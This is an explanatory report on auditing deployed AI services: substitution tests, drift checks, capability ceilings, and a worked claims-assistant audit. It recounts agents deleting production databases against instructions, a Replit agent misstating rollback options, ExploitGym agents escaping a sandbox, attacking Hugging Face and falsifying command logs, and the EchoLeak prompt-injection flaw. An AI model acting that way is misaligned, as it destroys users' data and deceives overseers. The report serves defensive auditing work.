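Zhang, Zhang and Qin designed their July 2026 test, IRIS, for a service that diverts only some requests. IRIS asks the service for random digits or coin tosses. Language models are bad at producing random strings, and each is biased in its own way, such as by favouring certain openings. A classifier trained on labelled strings marks a response as a *tell* if it would be unusual for the claimed model. IRIS then tests the hypothesis that tells are no more frequent than they would be in an honest service.

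The researchers mixed real responses from 17 commercial and open models. With 80 queries and 30% of traffic diverted, IRIS detected the diversion 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of honest audits. At 10% diverted, detection fell to 30%. These figures exclude 54 of the 272 model pairings, including pairs within the GPT-4 series, because the paired models behaved too similarly. This omission matters because a cheaper model from the same family is a natural substitute.

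The paper also calculates how many queries an audit needs before it starts. In one example, a provider secretly serves a small Qwen model at 4 bits instead of 16 for a tenth of requests. A response from the 4-bit version is a tell 42% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such tell, the auditor needs

ln(1/0.05) / (0.10 × 0.42) = 3.00 / 0.042 ≈ 72 queries

A budget of 72 queries is optimistic for a whole audit. In a control comparison of two honest 16-bit runs, up to 3% of responses were also tells. At that rate, 72 queries to an honest service would produce at least one tell 89% of the time. The auditor therefore has to count tells and compare the total with an honest baseline, which takes more queries. In a broader check, the researchers also calculated budgets meant to detect 30% diversion nine times out of ten. These averaged 112 queries, but only 17.8% of the pairings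 reached that target, mostly because the researchers had estimated each pair's tell rates from about 33 responses.

Larger models may be easier to check. In the same Qwen family, the detection rate for 4-bit weights rose from 35% at 0.6 billion parameters to 100% at 4 billion, using features that ignore answer length. But a difference alone is poor evidence of cheating if nearly every pair of providers differs. In a live audit of open models, IRIS could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs of providers nominally serving the same model.

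### Honest changes that look like substitution

A provider can change how a model runs without changing the model itself. *CertClaim* (Lu et al., November 2026) tested six auditing methods on honest services running Qwen3.5-27B in nine reasonable configurations, with different sampling settings, system prompts, precision and reasoning modes. Every method wrongly flagged the honest service as dishonest in at least one configuration. The distance test, the rank test and IRIS rejected the service in every audit when it switched reasoning off.

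Collecting more data makes false accusations of substitution more common. The tests assume one fixed reference configuration, so a larger sample makes them better at detecting real differences that have nothing to do with substitution. As the audit grew from one batch of coding tasks to four, false accusations based on the agent's behaviour rose from 23.7% to 37.0% on average. A wider tolerance doesn't help either. On a standardised scale, three permitted changes moved the agent's behaviour by 4.6 to 13.5, whereas three altered versions of the weights moved it by only 1.7 to 3.1, so any tolerance wide enough to accept the permitted changes would also accept the altered weights.

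Lu and colleagues' remedy is a *deployment contract*, a list of the configurations in which the provider may run the model. The auditor collects samples of honest behaviour in each configuration, compares the service with them, and rejects the provider's claim only if no single configuration explains all the evidence. If three configurations give p-values of 0.001, 0.02 and 0.30, the auditor does not reject the claim, because the third is a plausible explanation. The method never exceeded its false-alarm limit across the 18 settings, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. It ranked a substitute as more suspicious than an honest service 99.2% of the time, but only 87.7% of the time when the substitute was made by blending the claimed model's weights with a close relative's.

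The method needs several batches of honest runs for every configuration, and a longer list makes it easier for a dishonest provider to go undetected. The insurer also needs to detect more than fraud. If reasoning were switched off, the insurer would still have the right model, but the change could ruin the search for contradictions because effort settings can matter a lot. An alarm would then be wrong as a sign of substitution but correct as a warning of drift. The insurer's list should therefore contain only configurations it has tested and would accept.

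### The same tasks every month

Repeating a fixed set of tasks is the easiest of these tests to explain to a manager, and it measures the success rate, which the insurer cares about. The hypothesis is that this rate hasn't changed since approval. Suppose the insurer reruns 200 closed claims and finds that 14 have gone from success to failure and 4 from failure to success. The 182 unchanged claims provide no evidence about the direction of a change. If the success rate hadn't changed, the other 18 would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur about 3% of the time, so the 5-point fall is probably real.

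Small drops take far more data to detect. Catching a fall from 70% to 67% four times out of five would take about 3,700 tasks per run if the two runs were independent. Using the same tasks each time reduces that number, but a test on 200 files will still usually miss a change the size of the 3% drop that Anthropic eventually found in Claude Code. Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a weekly test would raise two or three a year.

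Intermittent faults are harder still to detect. At the initial rate of 0.8%, the misrouting of August 2025 would have affected only one or two of the 200 files, and perhaps none with sticky routing. The insurer should spread its runs over the day and send them by the same route as real claims. It can also monitor what its logs already record, such as searches per claim, length of answers and the model named in each response. These logs cover every request rather than a sample, and Laurenzo's analysis used similar information.

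If the insurer hosts an open model itself, it should test the file it downloads. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, ran 305 files from the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. Seven files, all heavily compressed versions of small models, solved at most 6 of 164 programming tasks. Higher-precision files of the same models worked. The broken files still produced text at normal speed, but a screen of 15 easy tasks, which takes about 30 seconds, caught all seven. None of 66 sampled files that passed the screen was broken, which by the zero-success formula puts the miss rate below about 4.4%.

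Easy tasks are good for detecting a broken model because healthy models almost never fail them, but that also makes them poor for identifying which model is running. Patodiya chose tasks that healthy models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters had all solved, so a provider could swap the largest for the smallest and still pass every task. To detect such a swap, the insurer needs to include some files that its assistant can only just handle.

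### Identity, drift and the ceiling

Patodiya rebuilt five of the broken files from the original weights, and each rebuild matched the published file exactly. Nobody had corrupted or swapped the files, so they would have passed an identity test against the intended file. That test would not have shown what one of the models, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, could do. A better method of compressing the same weights raised its score at three precision levels from zero to between 76 and 113 tasks out of 164.

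If the insurer's assistant, a rented model, has run at low effort with a small token budget since it was approved, every comparison with its answers from that day will pass, and none will show what it could do at a higher setting. A failed comparison also doesn't show whether the assistant has become better or worse. Among the services that Gao and colleagues audited, the statistical distance between two providers' outputs explained only about 39% of the variation in the difference between their programming scores.

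A match is still useful because it lets older evidence about the ceiling carry over. Suppose the insurer showed in June that its assistant could find contradictions in 300-page files. If the answers in December still match June's, that lower bound probably still applies to the current service, though this inference is only as strong as the test's ability to detect changes that would matter. If the answers no longer match, June's result still describes the old model and settings, but the insurer has to repeat the contradiction test before assuming the current service can do the same.

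## Incidents and usage data from companies

The insurer's assistant has approved no payments in a year, although its service account could write to the payments system the whole time. If it approves one tomorrow, it will be using an ability it already had. Such incidents are evidence that a system's deployment ceiling was higher than its everyday behaviour suggested.

Either an instruction or an enforced limit can keep a system from acting. An *instruction* is text the model reads, such as the insurer's sentence about payments, and it makes an action less likely. An *enforced limit* is a check outside the model, such as a database that rejects any write from the assistant's account, and it doesn't depend on what the model outputs. While the model follows its instructions, the two look the same to users. Telling them apart requires finding out what would happen if the model sent the forbidden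 command anyway.

### A code freeze that nothing enforced

Replit sells a tool that lets people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, was testing it in a 12-day experiment that NDTV describes. He had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing, but the agent deleted data from his live production database because it could write to that database while doing development work.

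Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that this "should never be possible". According to Fortune (2025), the company began automatically separating development databases from production ones, improved its system for undoing changes, and built a planning-only mode that lets users work with the agent without risking live code. With separate databases, an agent that ignores a freeze can damage only the development copy. Little is publicly known about what Replit had tested beforehand. Masad promised a postmortem to establish what had happened, so the company probably did not yet know how its protections had failed.

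The agent also told Lemkin that he could not roll back the database, but he recovered the data by hand. A model's description of what its system can do is therefore poor evidence of that system's permissions, even when the model has just used them.

### A token made for another job

PocketOS is a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car rental firms. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Jer Crane, describes an incident on 24 April 2026. The programming agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the product for testing changes, when it ran into a problem with a login credential. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the live database at Railway, the company's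 hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds, and the backups seemed to be gone too.

One of the agent's written rules was never to guess. Another, as Crane quotes it, prohibited destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. A hosted database isn't part of git, so an agent could have deleted the data without breaking that second rule. Crane correctly concludes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing", but they also cover only the cases their writers thought of.

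Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and says he had no idea that it could delete a database. He complains that Railway's tokens can't be restricted to particular operations or environments. Giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed, including some for a single project or environment, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. As he describes them, those tokens mainly restrict where a program can act rather than what it can do there. A token for the staging environment would have protected the live database, but one for managing the live product's web addresses might still have been able to delete it.

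Crane quotes Railway's chief executive as replying, "We have evals for this." Abdelwahab says Railway continuously tests its own agent, which works with a fixed set of tools and holds destructive changes for a person to review. If the chief executive meant those tests, they covered a different agent taking a different route. Volumes deleted through Railway's dashboard could be recovered for 48 hours, but the API that Cursor's agent called deleted them immediately.

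Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), a notice published a week later, extends the 48-hour delay to the API. An agent with the same token can still take a company offline, but the company can now restore its data. The change lowered the deployment ceiling without improving any model's behaviour. The model's skill had mattered little, because the deletion took a single command and the token was in a file.

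When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it listed the rules it had broken. That answer is weak evidence about the cause, because the model wrote it after the deletion, in reply to an angry question, and might have given much the same answer whatever the cause. It does suggest that the rules were in the text the model had received, and Crane confirms that the wording matches the rules.

### Permissions that were harmless one at a time

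Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions by searching a company's emails and documents. In 2025 the security firm Aim Security found a flaw in it, now known as EchoLeak. An outsider could send an email containing hidden instructions, and Copilot could then retrieve other company information and pass it to the sender, without anyone clicking on anything. *EchoLeak* (2025), a paper on the case, calls it the first real-world exploit of its kind in a production system. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers and knew of no attack on a customer.

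Each permission involved had an ordinary purpose. Copilot needed to read incoming mail and search company files, and its answers could cause a request to an outside server. Someone who reviewed these permissions separately might have approved them all, because the danger came from combining them. The flaw reached customers, whatever Microsoft tested before release. The insurer's assistant already reads letters from strangers and opens confidential files, so adding any way to send information out, such as email, would create the same danger.

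A related flaw, Shadowleak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. The stolen data would have left from OpenAI's servers, so the employer's own network logs might not have shown the theft, and clean logs would be little assurance that none had occurred. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, OpenAI fixed it in early August, and there is no evidence of real victims.

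### An evaluation that was not isolated

Replit and PocketOS relied on instructions where they needed enforced limits. OpenAI had an enforced limit in July 2026, but its models got through it.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models attack software by exploiting a specified flaw. Each agent worked in a sandbox without internet access. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they could all install software through one shared internal service. The incident began as a test of a capability ceiling, because OpenAI had left off its product safeguards to measure what the models were capable of (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

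Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an inquiry for METR, found that roughly 1,200 agents had turned a shared service into a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. Their instructions told them to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other method would fail. The agents discussed this rule at length and worked hard to get around it. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use.

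OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand, but the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws in the shared service. They then found other people's credentials on the internet and used those to go further. These were reachable capabilities in Sharkey and colleagues' sense, because the agents used each new position to gain more access. A list of their permissions on the first day would have included none of that access. At PocketOS, a forgotten token had set the deployment ceiling, but here the models' skill raised it, so an enforced limit that holds against one model may fail against a more capable one.

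OpenAI already had evidence that its agents could do more than the sandbox was supposed to allow, but the leaders responsible for responding didn't recognise its significance. In late May, an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop it. The shared service failed in early July, and OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July after security fixes.

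Both this incident and the one at PocketOS began when an agent met an obstacle. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of the ones discussed on the message board. A company that tests an agent only on jobs it can finish in the intended way may never see what the agent does when it gets stuck.

OpenAI later measured how often models try to compromise infrastructure on the same benchmark, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs in ChatGPT's production scaffold with its system prompt. This is good evidence that configuration, including instructions, can greatly change behaviour. But OpenAI changed the scaffold and the prompt together, said only that the rate "can" fall this far, and has a commercial interest in showing that its products are safer than its experiments. A lower rate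 also doesn't mean a lower capability ceiling. A hundredfold reduction would still leave seven of 700 agents making such attempts, and a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials that the others used. This estimate is crude, because the agents recruited one another and seven might never have formed a group.

Afterwards, OpenAI removed the shared service from the research environment and began moving risky work into more isolated sandboxes. It now requires automated monitoring of models' reasoning whenever it trains or tests a tool-using model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

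METR's inquiry was limited to six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts. Most were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, and it made mistakes. OpenAI also set the period under review and could remove confidential details. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of some commands they ran. The cases the investigators found were small experiments, but they show why a company shouldn't rely on a log that its agent can alter.

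### What incident records leave out

These cases prove that a gap between behaviour and the deployment ceiling can exist, but not how common it is. Security vendor Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved, but a rate also depends on how many agents were running. If companies had been running 20,000 agents, 188 cases would mean that nearly 1% had caused such damage. With 20 million agents, it would be about one in 100,000.

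Public reports also over-represent dramatic cases whose owners are willing to complain. Some companies will keep quiet about their own cases. Most importantly, the records omit gaps that never cause harm. For example, the insurer's assistant has had access to the payments system for a year, and no incident database would include that access.

Records of even well-known incidents can contain errors. Crane wrote his account about 30 hours after the deletion, when he had only a three-month-old backup. Abdelwahab and Tom's Hardware both report that Railway later recovered the database. But *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, lists "significant data loss" in a summary marked as AI-generated. A researcher counting permanent losses from such entries could easily include this one.

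It is also hard to know whether a ceiling test would have prevented these incidents. At Replit, checking whether the agent's account could write to live data would probably have been enough. At PocketOS, the test environment would have needed the same forgotten token in the same place, and an agent on a clean test machine might have passed. OpenAI did test its sandbox and missed the flaws. EchoLeak is the most encouraging case, because Aim Security's researchers in effect tested the deployment ceiling and found the problem before any known harm. However, flaws that such searches miss go unreported, and the flaws they do find seem easier to find in hindsight.

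### What developers disclose about their agents

Companies can often find very little about what an agent had to pass before it went on sale. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined public information on 30 prominent agents available at the end of 2025. They looked for information in eight safety and testing fields for each agent and found none for 135 of the 240 fields.

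| Kind of agent | Number of agents | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise platforms | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |

Developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and Staufer and colleagues found documented third-party testing for only three. Only four agents had a system card covering the agent itself rather than the underlying model. This matters because a test of Claude Opus 4.6 alone would not have included the token and tool that Cursor's agent used to do its damage at PocketOS.

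The index lists optional guardrails but no documented sandbox or other containment for seven of the 13 enterprise platforms. Six agents could run without human involvement once triggered by an event such as a new email. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, requires a person to approve actions by default, but automatically triggered agents can work without approval. HubSpot commissioned a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system, but published neither the method nor the results.

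Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% responded in any form, and only four of the 30 offered substantive comments. An empty field therefore means only that the researchers found nothing public. The testing may still have happened, and some suppliers may show their results to customers privately.

The index covers developers rather than the companies that deploy their agents, so it can't show how many customers check permissions themselves. Staufer and colleagues explain that this work often falls to the customer because the maker of an enterprise platform can't foresee every setting in which it will be used, although the customer can't inspect the model. They also cite a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies from the summer of 2025, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting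 with agents. The figure gives some idea of how many companies may face the problem, but not how many have tested for it, and Staufer and colleagues warn that such reports are prone to hype and conflicts of interest.

### Abilities that nobody uses

Deployed systems can also do useful work that nobody asks them to do. The main evidence comes from OpenAI, which sells the product. It found that output per active user was roughly eight times as high among the heaviest-using tenth of its business customers as at typical firms.

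Part of that gap follows from how OpenAI chose the groups. If a company sorts its customers by use, the top tenth will always be well above the middle, even when everyone uses the product sensibly. A software firm whose agents write code all day will also produce far more text than an insurer whose handlers ask for half-page summaries, and the insurer may have no use for more. The figure is an average over active users, so it leaves out employees who never open the tool.

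OpenAI's figures on plugins are more informative, because a plugin can supply the data that a task requires. Even at the firms with heavy use, nearly four fifths of active users did not use a plugin in a given week. Some had no need for one, but others were probably judging the model on work it did without the files the task required.

The design of the products may contribute. Staufer and colleagues observe that a single chat window can offer everything from answering a question to taking actions on websites, and they worry that users won't expect a request to have real consequences. The same design could also leave someone who has only asked it questions unaware that it can do anything else.

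Usage data can't show how much of a system's ability goes unused. The insurer's logs contain no request to look for contradictions in a 300-page file, so they put no upper bound on the system's success rate at that task, as a hundred failed attempts would have. The insurer would have to try the task at a suitable effort setting to find out whether its handlers were overlooking a useful ability or sensibly avoiding a poor one.

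Making fuller use of a system can also raise its deployment ceiling. Plugins provide access to company data, and such access helped make EchoLeak possible. More computing effort may add risk too. OpenAI found that the longer ExploitGym agents worked, the more likely they became to probe the sandbox and join the message board. If the insurer connects its archive so that the assistant can compare a claim with earlier ones, the assistant only needs to read those files. An account created for that purpose could restrict it to reading them. If the IT department reuses the old service account instead, the assistant will gain access to the archive and keep its access to payments.

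## How an audit is run, with a worked example

Before the insurer connects its archive, it needs to find out whether the assistant can spot contradictions in 300-page files and everything the assistant's service account can do. The insurer's own staff could answer both questions in a few weeks. How much the answers would reveal about the underlying model depends on the access its suppliers allow.

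### Who can test what

An auditor with *black-box* access can send requests to a model and read its outputs. *Grey-box* access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model gives each possible next token, or the right to fine-tune the model on the auditor's own data. With *white-box* access, the auditor can see and change everything that happens inside the model and train it however she likes. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three access levels by combining these kinds of access with the information a developer shares.

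| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal, such as the system prompt and a list of safeguards | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial, such as test methods and sample sizes | A large jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports | A step change, or a release decision that depends on the result |

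The insurer probably doesn't even reach AL1. Charnock and colleagues' black-box category covers testing before release, and it can include a helpful-only version, the model's unedited reasoning and a way to switch off the classifiers. A customer gets only the commercial product. Charnock and colleagues warn that such a product may also limit the number of requests, which can prevent a tester from collecting enough results.

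Retraining on one correct example recovered the hidden performance of both sandbaggers in Taylor and colleagues' game, but it needs at least grey-box access. One reason developers might refuse that access is that an outsider may be able to work out details of a model's size and design from token probabilities alone. Charnock and colleagues think developers can reduce most of the risk by keeping the weights on their own servers and letting auditors work through an interface.

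Time can limit an audit as much as access does. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives 20 business days as the minimum for most outside evaluations of a model, but developers often allow much less. Charnock and colleagues note that two organisations that tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 had less than a week. Testers with three weeks or less can run existing tests, but they usually can't build a scaffold for the model or repeat a test that went wrong, so a low score may reflect only the lack of time.

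*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) grades how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusion. Its AI Assurance Levels apply to a whole developer, including its records, staff and unreleased systems.

| Level | Length and access | What the audit can still miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, black-box | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation, and any deliberate concealment | Achievable |
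| AAL-2 | Months, grey-box, with staff interviews and internal records | Problems in areas that nobody sampled, and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years, white-box, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, with tamper-evident logs and hardware checks | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Possibly late 2027 |

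Brundage and colleagues wrote that AAL-1 was the peak of auditing practice at the time. At AAL-2, auditors rerun a sample of the developer's own tests, use the model's internals to look for sandbagging, and check that the model they tested is the one customers use. When Brundage and colleagues set dates for the two highest levels, they assumed that large investments would begin soon. They intend AAL-4 for uses such as verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China.

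No insurer will commission that kind of audit of its supplier. The levels are still useful when a supplier's brochure mentions an "independent audit", because the insurer can ask how long the audit lasted and what the auditors could see.

### What to ask the suppliers

The insurer has two suppliers to ask, the vendor of the claims assistant and the developer of the model inside it.

| What to ask for | Who has it | What the insurer can do with it |
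|---|---|---|
| The full system prompt and a list of tools and permissions | Vendor | Tell an inability from an instruction |
| The model version, effort setting, context length, and token, turn and time limits | Vendor | Reproduce the test and notice changes |
| Which requests a classifier blocks or sends to a fallback, and how a response shows it | Both | Count affected runs separately |
| Whether capability tests used a helpful-only or retrained version, with which elicitation methods and how many tasks | Developer | Judge how close the published scores are to the ceiling |
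| Whether any internal result conflicts with the published ones | Developer | Notice selective reporting |
| Advance notice of changes to any of this | Both | Know when to test again |

Charnock and colleagues include the system prompt and the permissions in their lowest level of disclosure, so a supplier that withholds them doesn't meet even that level. The question about conflicting results has a precedent in OpenAI, which once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. The insurer can't verify such a statement, but the supplier can easily provide one without revealing secrets.

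If the developer doesn't answer, the insurer can still test the product. It just has to limit its conclusions to the product.

### What the guidance and the law require

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, a voluntary draft guide written partly for companies that deploy AI. The guide covers elicitation under the name "performance optimisation". The US standards agency released the draft in January 2026 and accepted comments until the end of March, but it appears not to have published a final version by late 2026.

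NIST has since added other drafts. ANSI (2026), the American standards body, describes one from August that gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own assessments instead of relying on generic tests. NIST published a further draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on 24 November, with comments open until 22 February. Uplift studies measure how much an AI system improves what people can do.

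The EU Code of Practice requires more, but only of the model developers that sign it. They have to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which the Code doesn't define in practical terms. Charnock and colleagues believe their three levels match the standards it mentions, with AL1 corresponding to "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods. The Code also requires state-of-the-art elicitation. Its Appendix 3 requires evaluations to be reproducible and valid, both within the test and for real-world conditions.

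The EU's AI Act requires companies that use high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, assign people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. It does not require them to look for the capability ceiling. The insurer's assistant may not be high-risk, because the Act's entry for insurance covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health policies. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses of this kind. Companies should check which date now applies.

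An insurer that tests for a ceiling will therefore mostly be doing so for its own reasons.

### The procedure

The most practical guidance for it comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes this guidance as the network's first best-practice document, completed for a July meeting in Seoul. The guidance covers automated tests of models but leaves out safeguard and propensity tests, and it doesn't explain how to build a new test or interpret the results. It refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to testing agents, though it says many of its practices apply to them. The insurer needs nearly everything the guidance leaves out, so it has to treat the document as a starting point.

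An audit begins with a written definition of the ability being tested. "Understands long files" is too vague, because two auditors could test different things that both fit the definition. The definition should state what counts as success and what the test leaves out. Auditors also need to measure separate skills separately. If the assistant has to read scanned handwriting before it can compare two statements, a failure could come from either step.

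Next, the auditor records the serving configuration, including the provider, model version, context length, effort setting and whether the safeguards are on. Even with the temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero, results can vary between runs depending on how the provider groups requests on its servers.

She then divides the tasks into sets that don't overlap. The network suggests two to five *exploratory* tasks for trying things by hand, 70 to 80% of the tasks for *tuning* the settings, and 20 to 30% for the final *evaluation*. Nobody looks at the evaluation tasks until the settings are final. These percentages are a rule of thumb, and someone with 50,000 tasks wouldn't need 35,000 of them for tuning.

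The network recommends comparing results on the exploratory tasks with published scores to check that the provider isn't running the model in a degraded state. Five tasks are enough to catch a service that returns gibberish, but too few to detect a ten-point drop in its score.

During tuning, the auditor records each change, her reason for it and its effect. She should change one layer at a time where she can, because if she changes the prompt, tools and token budget together and the score rises, she can't tell which of them had been limiting the assistant. The AI Security Institute adds that an experiment needs a proper baseline and a pilot run, and that researchers should report the changes that didn't help so that colleagues don't repeat them. Finally, the auditor runs the evaluation tasks with the chosen settings, reads the transcripts and reports every setting along with the score.

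### Errors that lower a score and errors that raise it

Refusals lower a score, and so do token limits that stop a run early. Technical faults can too, as when the scoring program accepts "214" but rejects "page 214". An auditor looking for a ceiling searches for such faults because each one she fixes brings the score closer to what the model can do.

Other errors raise the score. The International Network lists models that looked up benchmark answers online, disabled the checks they were failing, or found solution files left in the test environment. A model may also have seen the questions in training. That is unlikely here because the insurer's closed claims are private, but the claim files themselves can contain the answers.

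Tuning inflates scores in a less obvious way. Suppose an auditor tries ten prompts, each with a true success rate of 50%, and scores each on 100 tasks. The standard error of each score is 5 points. The best of ten independent scores is on average about 1.5 standard errors above the true rate, so the winning prompt would score nearly 58%. The inflation is usually smaller if every prompt is scored on the same 100 tasks, but it doesn't disappear. The auditor can remove it by scoring the winning prompt again on a fresh set of tasks.

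When another model grades the answers, its mistakes can push the score either way. The network advises checking its grades against human ones on a representative sample. If the grader passes a share a of the wrong answers and fails a share b of the right ones, the auditor can correct the reported rate:

true rate = (reported rate − a) / (1 − a − b)

With a reported rate of 60%, a = 5% and b = 15%, the true rate is 0.55/0.80, or about 69%.

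Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. If six refusals and six leaked answers affect the same test, the total may look right even though twelve results are wrong. The network sensibly tells evaluators to read failed and anomalous runs in particular, but an auditor should also read a sample of the successes. If she repairs only failures, she will correct the errors that lowered the score and keep the ones that raised it.

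### The claims assistant: finding contradictions

Every figure in this example is invented. The insurer gives an engineer and a senior claims handler three weeks. They collect 400 closed claims with long files. In each file, a handler had found two statements that couldn't both be true. The assistant succeeds on a file if it gives the page of both statements and lists no more than two other pairs. Without that limit, it could succeed by listing a large number of pairs.

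The network notes that a company screening job applicants might care more about missing good candidates or about letting weak ones through, depending on its aims. Similarly, the insurer tolerates two false alarms per file because a handler can check a pair in minutes, whereas a missed contradiction may cost thousands.

The auditors randomly assign 4 files to exploration, 296 to tuning and 100 to the final evaluation. They keep claims from the same accident together so that nothing learned in tuning reveals an answer in the final evaluation. The handler reads the four exploratory transcripts and sees that the assistant took one answer from a colleague's closing note. The engineer then removes such notes from all 400 files.

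By default, the assistant runs at medium effort with a budget of one million tokens and no way to search a file. The auditors try six configurations on the tuning files.

| Arrangement (invented figures) | Files solved, of 296 | Runs stopped by the token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 124 (42%) | 118 |
| High effort | 115 (39%) | 151 |
| Search tool | 139 (47%) | 104 |
| Four million tokens | 166 (56%) | 17 |
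| Four million tokens and search tool | 207 (70%) | 9 |
| Four million tokens, search tool and high effort | 210 (71%) | 14 |

High effort alone seems to make the assistant slightly worse, apparently because the model reasons at greater length and more of its runs reach the limit before it answers (see the last column). Anyone who had tried only that setting would have concluded that extra effort didn't help with this work.

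Changing one layer at a time can also miss gains that come from combining layers. The search tool alone adds 15 solved files and the larger budget alone adds 42, but together they add 83. Once single changes have shown which layers matter, the auditors need to test the promising ones together. They choose the larger budget with the search tool, because high effort adds only three more files and costs more.

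Now they open the 100 evaluation files. The default settings solve 42 and the chosen settings solve 68, close to the 70% from tuning, so there is little sign of overfitting. For a success rate p on n tasks, the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval, with z = 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The interval is about 33% to 52% for the default and 58% to 76% for the chosen settings. Because both were tested on the same files, the auditors can also compare the results file by file. With the chosen settings, the system solved 31 files that it had failed with the default, and failed 5 that it had solved. If the two were equally good, a split that uneven would occur less than once in 50,000 tests. The gain is 26 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 15 to 37.

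These intervals estimate how the assistant would do on similar files it hasn't seen. NIST's statistical report AI 800-3 distinguishes this from accuracy on a fixed set of tasks. Repeating the runs would make the score on these 100 files more precise, but learning much more about next month's files would require testing more files. The intervals also can't correct for how the insurer chose the files. A handler had noticed each of these contradictions, and those that everybody missed may well be harder to detect.

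Of the 32 runs that failed at the chosen settings, 27 finished with a wrong answer, 3 reached the larger limit, and 2 were blocked by a classifier. Raising the limit further would therefore gain little, but a better prompt or scaffold might still correct some of the 27 wrong answers.

### The claims assistant: paying a claim

For payments, the auditors build a copy of the system with a dummy ledger. They write 100 claimants' letters, each with a hidden order to pay, and the assistant obeys none of these orders. The zero-success formula gives an upper bound of 2.95% on the rate at which it obeys. The insurer handles 20,000 claims a month, so this result is consistent with as many as 590 wrongful payments a month.

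That figure assumes that every claim contains a hidden order. If one claim in a thousand does, the insurer receives 20 such letters a month, and the bound is 0.59 payments a month, or about seven a year. But a determined fraudster will send more than one letter. At a rate of 2.95% per letter, 50 independent attempts would have a 78% chance of producing at least one payment.

Then the engineer runs a test without the model. She logs in to the copy with the assistant's service account, which has the same permissions as the live one, and sends a payment of one cent, which goes through. The check takes less than an hour and involves no statistics. Testing ten thousand more clean letters would have lowered the bound, but she still wouldn't have learned that the account could pay.

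The IT department removes the permission, and the engineer tries again. This time the payments system rejects the payment. The insurer can now say that the assistant can't pay a claim through this account, whatever the model writes, which is a much stronger finding than "below 2.95%". The assistant could still find another way in, as the agent at PocketOS did with a forgotten token, so the engineer also searches every folder it can open for passwords and keys.

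An insurer that checks permissions first may not need the letters to audit payments. It would still need them to test for harm the assistant could do with permissions it has to keep, such as following instructions in a claimant's letter to write a misleading summary.

### What it costs, and what a small firm can do

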